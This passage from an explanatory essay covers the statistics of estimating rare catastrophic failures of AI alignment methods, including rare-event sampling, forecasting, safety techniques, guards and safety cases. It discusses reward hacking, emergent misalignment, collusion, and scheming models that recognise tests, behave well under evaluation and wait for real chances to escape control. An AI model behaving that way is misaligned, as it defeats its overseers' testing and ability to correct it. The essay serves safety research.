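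Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the chance of failure to depend on whether the previous test failed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the conservative approach to self-driving cars and extends it to records that include some failures. Both changes would matter for AI systems, but neither makes up for a small sample.

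### Whether weaker systems are evidence about stronger ones

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a track record helps only if the new product belongs to the same population as the old ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. AI developers face this problem whenever their systems become more capable.

The blog post *Alignment is not solved* says current alignment work is "on easy mode". It reports that simple training changes have almost eliminated one kind of misbehavior by AI agents in Anthropic's models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But people can still understand what these models produce, and they rely on that understanding to make training data, review transcripts and measure progress. A method that relies on it might stop working once people can no longer understand what models produce, and its earlier successes would not indicate that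 this was about to happen.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a more optimistic researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks that developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso thinks progress has been extremely smooth, and that new models cost too much and improve too slowly during training for any one to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, each generation is a reasonable guide to the next, and the critical number is well above one. The argument is weaker for a system that is waiting for a good opportunity, because its visible behavior might change all at once even if its capabilities grew smoothly from one generation to the next.

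OpenAI tested whether WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, could predict how its models misbehave in actual use. The predictions were fairly accurate despite a gap of two to three years between the two sets of data. They were least accurate where use had changed most, especially for misbehavior by agents. That is a bad sign for predicting catastrophes, which would most likely come from agents doing things that earlier models couldn't.

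Even a small doubt about whether evidence from older systems applies to the next generation can outweigh a long record. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it doesn't apply, and that in this case there is a 50% chance of at least one failure among the 100 new systems. The total risk is then at least 2.5%, even if the developer has already trained a million sound older systems.

Assessors of self-driving cars have the same difficulty with software updates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods that carry over evidence from before a change, on the assumption that the change is an improvement. That assumption may be reasonable for a bug fix, but a more capable AI system could also be better at hiding its aims. The same article describes staged deployment, in which developers gather evidence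 from a small fleet before deploying a larger one. AI developers could similarly start with a few instances of one system, though this would test only that system and not the method that produced it.

### Running the training process in many simulated worlds

Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, suggests a way to get a larger sample. Developers would write their alignment process as a program and run it from start to finish in many simulated environments. Each environment would have its own synthetic training data, simulated people, and rule for what counts as a failure, such as the AI taking control or someone using it to kill everyone. Developers could run each simulation long enough to see consequences that they could never safely test in reality.

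The guarantee is statistical. If the process works in many environments drawn at random from some distribution, it will probably work in another environment from the same distribution. This applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. Kalai thinks a broad range of simulations is safer than one detailed model of the real world, which gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

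This approach handles correlation better than a simple count of systems. All 100 systems in the running example will share one world, so each simulation could include all 100 and record whether a catastrophe followed. Developers would then need 300 simulated worlds without a catastrophe to support a limit of 1%. That still takes 30,000 training runs, but the result would already reflect shared causes, the critical number and the effect of any checks.

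The practical obstacles are severe. Kalai calls the proposal expensive and says it needs more work on efficiency to be practical. The simulations also have to be complex enough to produce the failures developers worry about. A simulated world rich enough to train a superhuman system might be nearly as hard to build as the system itself, and a simpler one could miss the failures that appear only at high capability. The idea looks more useful for finding bad methods than for certifying good ones, because one catastrophe in a realistic simulation would be a strong reason to reject a method, while 300 successes would leave open whether the simulations were realistic.

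### Counting how often repeated training goes wrong

Repeating real training runs with different random seeds is cheaper, but researchers rarely do it on a large scale. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, used a single seed for most of its conditions because more runs would have cost too much. At 95% confidence, one run without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%.

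Repeated training runs of other networks can also generalize very differently, as with BERT. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which the networks all scored above 99% on data like their training data. In the most variable case, their scores on a different kind of data ranged from close to 0% to over 90%.

Other results suggest less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 pre-training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Most runs went similarly, but a few were outliers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning schedules all led to similar misalignment when models were fine-tuned on harmful data. An average over runs could be consistent with either large or small variation, but a failure rate depends on the outliers.

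Several recent experiments have counted how many runs produced an unwanted trait. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tried to pass a hidden preference from one model to another in 25 runs, using five models and five seeds. The preference transferred in fewer than 20% of the runs, and the rate differed between models. The researchers dropped this part of the study because the transfer was too unreliable, but that inconsistency is what someone estimating a failure rate needs to measure.

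Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and the other seven with neither.

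Of the 24 runs, 7 produced misalignment. If runs of the same model were independent, we would expect about one model to be misaligned with both seeds, but two were. These counts suggest a correlation of about 0.4 between two runs of the same model, although 12 models are far too few for a precise figure. At that level, repeating the run with any number of new seeds would give no more information than two or three independent tests.

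The results also show that small models can be a poor guide to large ones. Among the models with more than 200 billion parameters, 5 of 6 runs produced misalignment, compared with 2 of 18 among the smaller ones. A developer who relied on the smaller models would have underestimated the rate by a factor of more than seven. The researchers caused the misalignment deliberately, so neither figure estimates the failure rate of normal training. Failure rates can also differ between models of about the same size. *Countdown-Code* (2026) put several such models through identical training and then tested how often they cheated on programming tasks. The rate was 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 17% for Qwen3-8B.

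Small models can be a good guide to large ones for behavior that both show. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. It covered 325 training runs on programming problems, with 33 training recipes and two sizes of model, and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. The timing varied considerably between runs of the same recipe, and models that hacked more at the start didn't always reach that level sooner.

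They then used ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters to build a simulator, and predicted when hacking would take over in a model with 4 billion. The median prediction was off by 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the larger model was off by 23.5%, because so few runs are a noisy sample. A simulator built from runs of a small model can sometimes predict better than a handful of runs of the larger one. But the larger model was only about seven times the size of the smaller one, both learned the same hacks on the same problems, and a detector could recognize those hacks. None of these conditions would hold for a disposition that appears only in much larger models and stays hidden.

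Many small training runs could reveal a problem before a single large run does. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow because training typically either succeeds or fails. The share of random seeds that succeed changes gradually with size, but someone who trains one model of each size sees a jump. If dangerous dispositions develop in the same way, a few seeds in 100 might show them at a size where most runs still look safe. A developer who trained only one model at that size would probably miss them.

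A large company could train enough small models to measure a low failure rate. The 325 runs in SimHack took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 each, so 30,000 similar runs would take about 830,000 GPU-hours. A company with 10,000 of the same GPUs could finish them in three and a half days. If none of the runs failed, the company would have good evidence that small models trained with that recipe fail less than once in 10,000 runs. But because all the runs would share the recipe, they would amount to only one test of any flaw that appears only when developers use the recipe to train a much larger model.

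## Estimating rare failures within a single model

Although nobody can train 30,000 frontier systems to measure a failure rate, anyone with access to a trained model can run it a million times. People will use the model far more often than that. If it gives a million answers without a failure, the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of 3 failures per million answers. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

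The rate of rare failures within a single model is a rate per action, not per system. Researchers have made much more progress on estimating it than on estimating the per-system rate, because they can test their estimates on small models where the true rate is known.

Rare failures can come from unusual requests, or from unusual answers to ordinary requests, since language models choose their words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind by giving five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest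 of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. A test that takes one answer per request would miss nearly all of these failures.

### Extending a line from the test to actual use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast what will happen in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries from the same source as the queries the model will get in use.
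2. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability* $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behavior.
3. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out the tiny values.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score above $\psi$, and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to the point where only one query in $n$ scores higher, where $n$ is the number of queries in the deployment. This gives the score $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

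The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. The largest of many random draws tends to follow one of three distributions, whatever distribution the draws come from. Jones and colleagues assume the maximum follows the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this plot.

If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\ln(1/p)$ for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in a million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and it keeps shrinking by that factor:

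| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 1 in 750 chance of seeing a bad answer, while a deployment with a million queries would have about a 74% chance of producing at least one.

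### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they had a model write 100,000 queries that might draw out the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing the key information, which takes a single pass through the model.

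The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 queries to estimate the probability of failure on the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of thousands or more. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line-fitting method.

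They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment. With 1,000 test queries, the average error rose only from 1.1 to 1.4 orders of magnitude as the deployment grew from 10,000 queries to 500,000. This is encouraging because it suggests the forecasts get worse slowly as the deployment outgrows the test set.

In another test, closer to the failures that matter here, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that set a model's role) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They looked at cases where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned answer the likelier one, and forecast the highest probability that answer would reach with any prompt in the larger set. The forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler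 method. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The deployments in these experiments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests. A billion real queries would be six orders of magnitude more than 1,000 test queries. Jones and colleagues think this would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on their plot, but that is true only if the larger set contains nothing new.

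### Why the forecast is usually too high, and when it is too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method tends to overestimate risk even when the tail is straight. Because of how the method fits the ten highest scores, their scatter around the true line makes the fitted line too flat, so it reaches "one in a million" at too high a score.

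For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average error is equivalent to forecasting for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. At 1,000 times the size, it is equivalent to forecasting for one almost ten times larger. Both errors overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

The shape of the tail can add to this bias or cancel it. If very high scores are more common than a straight line implies, the forecast is lower. Schwarzer and Niekum checked several risk measures on real chatbot conversations and found that the shape varied greatly across measures and sample sizes, so no single correction would work for all of them.

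The dangerous exception is a rare kind of query that the test happens to miss. If a share $\epsilon$ of queries is of this kind, the chance that it is absent from a test of $m$ queries but present in a deployment of $N$ is

$$(1-\epsilon)^m\,\bigl(1-(1-\epsilon)^N\bigr)$$

In the earlier example, with 1,000 test queries and a million in use, extrapolating the line gives a forecast of about 1.3 bad answers in total. If one query in 10,000 uses a new trick that works half the time, there is a 90% chance that the test contains no such query, and its results would then show no sign of the trick. The deployment would contain about 100 of these queries and produce about 50 bad answers, nearly 40 times the forecast.

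| How common the dangerous kind is | Expected in the test | Expected in use | Chance that only the deployment contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% |

The blind spot covers about three orders of magnitude, the gap between the test size and the deployment size. It would cover six if the deployment had a billion queries. Enlarging the test shrinks the blind spot only slowly. A test needs 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including even one query of the 1-in-10,000 kind. The line describes that kind properly only if most of the ten highest scores come from it, which takes well over 100,000 test queries.

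Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast. They gave small models a secret password and trained them to reduce the forecast error on attempts to extract it. The first version of this training often made the models more predictable by making them leak more, so the researchers blocked any change that raised the risk of a leak. With that fix, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and leaks became far rarer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the error fell by a factor of only 1.4, partly because it was smaller to begin with. But the training data included examples of the rare attack, so the method does little for kinds of query that nobody has thought of.

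### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Step 2 of the forecast requires a very small probability for each query, and measuring it by brute force is expensive. Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offer cheaper ways. Both rely on *importance sampling*, which means drawing samples from a distorted model $q$ that fails more often than the original model $p$, then correcting for the distortion:

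$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the sampled answers, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the distorted model does so once in ten. Among 500 answers from the distorted model, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimate comes to 1 in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate. In 500 answers from the original model, there would almost certainly be no failures.

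Angell and colleagues make the unsafe copy by *steering*. They record a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, take the average difference, and add it to the model's activity while it writes. The corrections become erratic if the copy strays too far from the original, so the researchers can blend the two models or switch back to the original after the first few words. The estimates matched brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000.

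Small changes in wording can greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. In one study, another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about 1 in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single query is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in use. But estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The split was random, so most of the original requests had versions in both groups, which made prediction easier than it would be for requests on new subjects.

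*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from physics that needs no unsafe copy of the model. The method starts with a complete text, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favors the rare property. Over many repetitions the texts show the property more strongly, and a correction recovers how likely the model was to write them under ordinary sampling. The paper tests this on a tiny model trained on children's stories, estimating how often it writes something very hard to read. With about the same number of generated words as direct sampling, the method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude lower. For the rarest texts, some estimates changed by nearly their own size when the run was twice as long, so they are probably right only to within an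 order of magnitude.

Readability varies by degree, so a search can move step by step toward texts that are harder to read. Many catastrophic actions don't vary this way, since an agent either deletes the database or does not. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested Dorman and colleagues' method on events with known probabilities and report that it found none of those rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They also point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure to build the unsafe copy, and that collecting those can be as hard as the original problem.

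Yang and colleagues instead adjust the weights of a copy of the model to make the event more likely, guided by a substitute measure that rises as the copy gets closer to producing the event. They tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the compute used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the known probability. Many of the test events were as simple as a certain word appearing in the text, and the larger of the two models tested had only 2.6 billion parameters.

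Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They pause it at intervals as it writes and give more of the sampling budget to the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure.

All of these methods can miss failures that the search doesn't reach. Suppose a model can fail in two unrelated ways, each with a 1 in a million chance, and the unsafe copy makes only one of them common. A thousand samples would give a stable estimate of 1 in a million, which is half the true risk. If the second way were 100 times as likely as the first, the estimate would look just as stable but be about 100 times too low.

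### Estimates that do not need a failing input

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how likely a network is to behave catastrophically by analyzing its structure instead of searching for inputs that cause the behavior, so that an estimate is possible even if nobody can find such an input. For example, suppose an action is catastrophic only if 20 separate features are all active inside the network, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active is $0.01^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling.

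As with redundant programs, the weak point is the assumption of independence. If one unusual topic comes up once in a million inputs and activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least one in a million, which is 34 orders of magnitude higher than the estimate. Much of the Center's research is about representing a network's internal activity well enough to capture such correlations.

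*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches to estimating how often a small language model's top choice for the next word is a particular, very unlikely word. One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the word. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. One extrapolation method splits each recorded pattern of activity into the part that favors the target word and the rest, then recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 10,000 recorded patterns into 100 million artificial ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, but searching for inputs did better.

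*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the best method depends on which errors matter most. For the rarest words, the input search often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, which is the worst error for safety. The recombination method never returns zero but tends to overestimate. The paper proposes a third method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so that nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up a one-in-a-billion event. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer estimating the risk of a catastrophic failure should probably prefer the recombination method for the same reason.

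The Alignment Research Center has since gone back to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that a calculation that uses no samples can be more efficient than sampling for wide, untrained networks with random weights. Work on trained networks is at a much earlier stage. The Center has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, and says that even matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. Frontier models have billions of times as many parameters, so developers can't plan on having this method soon.

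### Models that recognize tests

Every estimate in this section is a probability over some set of inputs, and it applies to actual use only if the model behaves the same way on those inputs as on real ones. A model that can distinguish tests from real use breaks this assumption. A real opportunity to do harm then falls under Schwarzer and Niekum's exception, because it is a rare kind of input that is missing from every test, however large.

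How well tests reveal misbehavior depends on how often the model mistakes them for reality. Suppose a model would take any real opportunity to escape its developers' control, but behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested. If it mistakes 1% of tests for reality, it will misbehave in about 1% of the tests that offer such an opportunity, and testers will soon notice. If it mistakes only one test in 10 million for reality, a million such tests have about a 10% chance of catching it.

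According to the Alignment Research Center, a benign model would almost never act catastrophically by accident. An estimator that could tell a catastrophic failure rate of one in 10 million from practically zero would therefore distinguish a benign model from a deceptive one, even if its estimate was off by a factor of 100.

This is a good argument, but it depends on the model making mistakes on the inputs that testers use. A model that waited for a signal no tester could fake, such as proof that it controlled a large amount of money, would never be fooled, so its failure rate in tests would be zero. The argument also requires a reliable way to recognize a catastrophic action, which the Center says nobody yet knows how to build. Angell and colleagues have a similar problem because they use an AI judge to decide which answers are harmful, and they note that a capable misaligned system could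 get harmful behavior past it.

Unsafe copies can also show what a model is capable of, because steering the model or changing its weights might make it misbehave even when it suspects a test. But the correction then depends on how likely the original model was to behave that way on the same test input. If the original recognized the test, that probability is very low, and the estimate is correct for the test but useless for predicting how often the model fails in actual use.

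Believing it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems in 2026 thought they were in a simulation, and they might be less reckless if they believed the stakes were real. Developers therefore need to know how a model's behavior changes with what it believes, not just how often it recognizes a test. Counting how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning is even less informative, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

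One partial remedy is to use real requests from past use, which a model should find hard to tell from new ones. Jones and colleagues suggest this, along with running the forecast continuously during deployment so that developers could see the highest elicitation probability rising before a failure happened. This would work best for failures that ordinary users trigger. It would not cover opportunities that have never come up before, which a patient scheming model would wait for.

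### From one model to a rate per system

Even for accidental failures, the required rates are lower than anyone has measured. Suppose that each of the 100 systems in the running example handles ten million requests a day for ten years, for a combined total of about 3.65 trillion. To keep the chance of even one catastrophic answer below 1%, the rate per request would have to be below about 1 in 365 trillion. The rarest events that Yang and colleagues checked were about 365,000 times more common.

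Even a perfect estimate of one model's failure rate would be only one data point about the method that produced the model. It would be most useful for ruling out causes of failure that affect every system. Suppose that each of 100 systems has a 1% chance of failing, that half of this comes from causes shared by all of them, and that developers prove one system is sound. This rules out the shared causes, so the chance that all 100 fail drops from 0.5% to zero. But the chance of at least one failure only drops from about 40% to about 39%, because the other 99 systems can still fail independently. Studying one system closely therefore removes most of the risk if a catastrophe requires many systems to fail, but almost none if one failure is enough.

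To deal with the individual causes, developers would have to examine every system before release. The estimates would then add to the detection coverage of the other checks, but nobody knows by how much, because none of the experiments described here looked for a disposition that a model concealed. Researchers could measure this by planting concealed dispositions in models, as in AuditBench, and counting how often the estimates detected them.

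## What to do when the required rate cannot be shown

Training 20 systems without a failure shows only that a method fails less than about 14% of the time. The running example requires a rate of 0.01%, and studying single models closely doesn't establish a rate that low. Developers can change their plans so that a higher failure rate is tolerable, or look for evidence other than failure counts.

### Training fewer systems

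If one failure is enough for catastrophe, training ten systems instead of 100 raises the tolerable failure rate from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. With a single system it rises to 1 in 100, so the method from the opening example, which works 99% of the time, would just meet the limit. Proving a rate of 1 in 100 would still take about 300 systems without a failure, but it is a far less extraordinary claim than 1 in 10,000.

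The price is concentration. Everyone would run instances of the same few systems, and if one of those failed, there would be little left to resist it. Suppose that failures are independent and that defenders need ten times the attackers' capability, so the critical number depends on how many systems there are:

| Systems trained | Critical number | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.2% |
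| 50 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.76% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

Ten systems are the worst choice in this table, because one failed system would face only nine sound ones. Going from 100 systems to ten makes the requirement about 40 times stricter. But these figures assume that developers know the balance between attack and defense. If there is a 10% chance that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe however many systems there are, the tolerable rate for 100 systems is only about 1 in 950, and training a single system is safer. A single system would also give its owner enormous power, so developers would need to reserve more of the risk limit for misuse.

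### Making systems differ on purpose

Developers could instead train many systems in deliberately different ways. Suppose they have several unrelated alignment methods, and each has a 1% chance of failing on every system it trains. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for 100 systems:

| How developers train the 100 systems | 10 failures are enough | 20 failures are enough | 60 failures are enough |
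|---|---|---|---|
| One method for all | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two methods, 50 systems each | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Ten methods, 10 systems each | 9.6% | 0.4% | practically zero |

Using diverse methods helps only if the world can withstand the failure of every system that one method produces. Otherwise each extra method is another way for things to go wrong. With a critical number of 20, using two methods instead of one doubles the risk.

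Models from different companies make similar mistakes, which suggests that real methods would also share some causes of failure. When the tolerable failure rate is very low, using different methods helps a lot only if they share almost no causes of failure.

Engineers have had some success with diversity. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Airbus flight controls that use diverse software have apparently never had a critical failure, despite enormous use. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular case. A regulator could reasonably encourage diversity but shouldn't let a developer claim a lower failure rate because of it.

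### Combining safety techniques

A developer can also apply several alignment techniques to the same system, in the hope that at least one works. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that ten techniques that always fail together protect no better than one.

In the running example, four independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would be enough to reach a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But if just 1% of each technique's failures came from causes that defeat all four, the combined rate would be about 1 in 900. A fifth technique with the same weakness would barely lower it.

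Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by comparing seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail:

- The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers don't use it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models become deceptive early in training.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Something triggers emergent misalignment.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing it.
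- Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways.

They ran no experiments. For each pair, they judged from the literature and their own reasoning whether the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the ones they prefer | Capability jumps, early deception, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalization |
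| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad generalization; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, bad generalization |
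| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and a stronger model learns from the combined result | Cost, bad generalization |

(For iterated amplification, the text of the paper is less favorable than its table and says that deception and collusion are possible.)

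The techniques that fit most easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses. Human feedback has five, and adding AI feedback and weak-to-strong training removes none of them. Debate and representation engineering are a much better pair, because bad generalization is the only condition under which both clearly fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining these two, although nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose system. They think Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but cost more than private companies are likely to accept.

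They also argue that researchers should often prefer an unreliable technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails in the usual ways. Suppose a developer's main technique fails on 10% of systems. Adding a second technique that fails on 5%, all of them systems where the first also fails, leaves 5% unprotected. Adding one that fails on 30%, but independently of the first, leaves only 3% unprotected.

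Dung and Mai's comparison of the seven techniques is a sensible start, but they call it exploratory, and it can't supply a failure rate. It doesn't estimate how likely each weakness is, so a pair of techniques that shares one very likely weakness could be worse than a pair that shares three. Six of the seven techniques share the weakness of bad generalization, which is also close to a description of the failures that matter most here.

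### A part simple enough to have no faults

In one arrangement, the probabilities for two imperfect parts do multiply. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex main system with a "possibly perfect" backup, one so simple that it may have no dangerous faults, as at Sizewell B.

Let $p_A$ be the chance that the main system fails on a given demand, and $p_B$ the chance that the backup has any dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. Then

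$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Two failure rates wouldn't multiply like this because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, a difficult demand makes both parts more likely to fail. But whether the backup has a fault doesn't depend on the demand. A failure of the main system suggests that the demand was difficult, but it isn't evidence about whether the backup was built correctly.

In one example, the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of being faulty. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. Causes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what they have to do, add another 1 in 100,000, for a total of 2 in 100,000. Better systems could cut the product to 1 in 100 million, but the shared causes would keep the total above 1 in 100,000.

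A fuel emergency in 2005 shows what a shared cause can look like. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel computer in charge couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had made the same conceptual mistake in the fuel control system and the warning system about when a fuel computer counts as healthy.

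Showing that a system is probably perfect also has an advantage when the system will be in use for a long time. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, gives the example of a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For a 99% chance of surviving 100 demands, it needs a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 per demand, and for 10,000 demands, at most one in a million. But 99% confidence that the system is perfect gives at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of demands.

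In the running example, suppose that each of the 100 systems has an independent 1% chance of being a failure, and that developers put all of them behind the same simple guard, which has a 1% chance of being faulty. The chance that at least one system is a failure is about 63%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63% × 1%, or 0.63%. This is within the limit, with no improvement in the alignment method. The result holds even if a failed system searches for flaws in the guard, because the calculation already assumes that a faulty guard never works.

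The guard has to prevent every route to catastrophe. Shared causes, including routes that the designers never thought of, can add at most about 0.37%. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why guarding is easier for some machines than for others. Conventional software can check whether a drone has left its permitted airspace and steer it back. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognize pedestrians, so it usually needs machine learning itself. Before a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car repeatedly reclassified a woman walking a bicycle, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle.

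A guard for a general-purpose AI system would have to detect dangerous plans, and nobody can reduce that task to a few lines of code. A simple device could cut the system off from the internet, but the system might still persuade a person to act for it. Stricter isolation would make the guard more reliable but the system less useful.

Developers can't avoid this problem by claiming that the trained network is perfect. They would need to understand how the network works to support that claim, and its behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody designed. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present, so they prefer to surround networks with simpler parts.

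### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Developers who combine guards, audits and several training techniques need a way to judge whether the combination makes a system safe enough. Many industries use a *safety case*, which breaks the claim that a system is safe enough into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how to write one for advanced AI. Developers define what they want to deploy and where, list the unacceptable outcomes, and justify their assumptions about the setting. They then divide the whole into smaller subsystems, estimate the risk from each one acting alone, and finally estimate the risk from subsystems interacting. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument:

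- *Inability*: the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: it couldn't do so given the guards and monitoring around it.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts say that it is safe.

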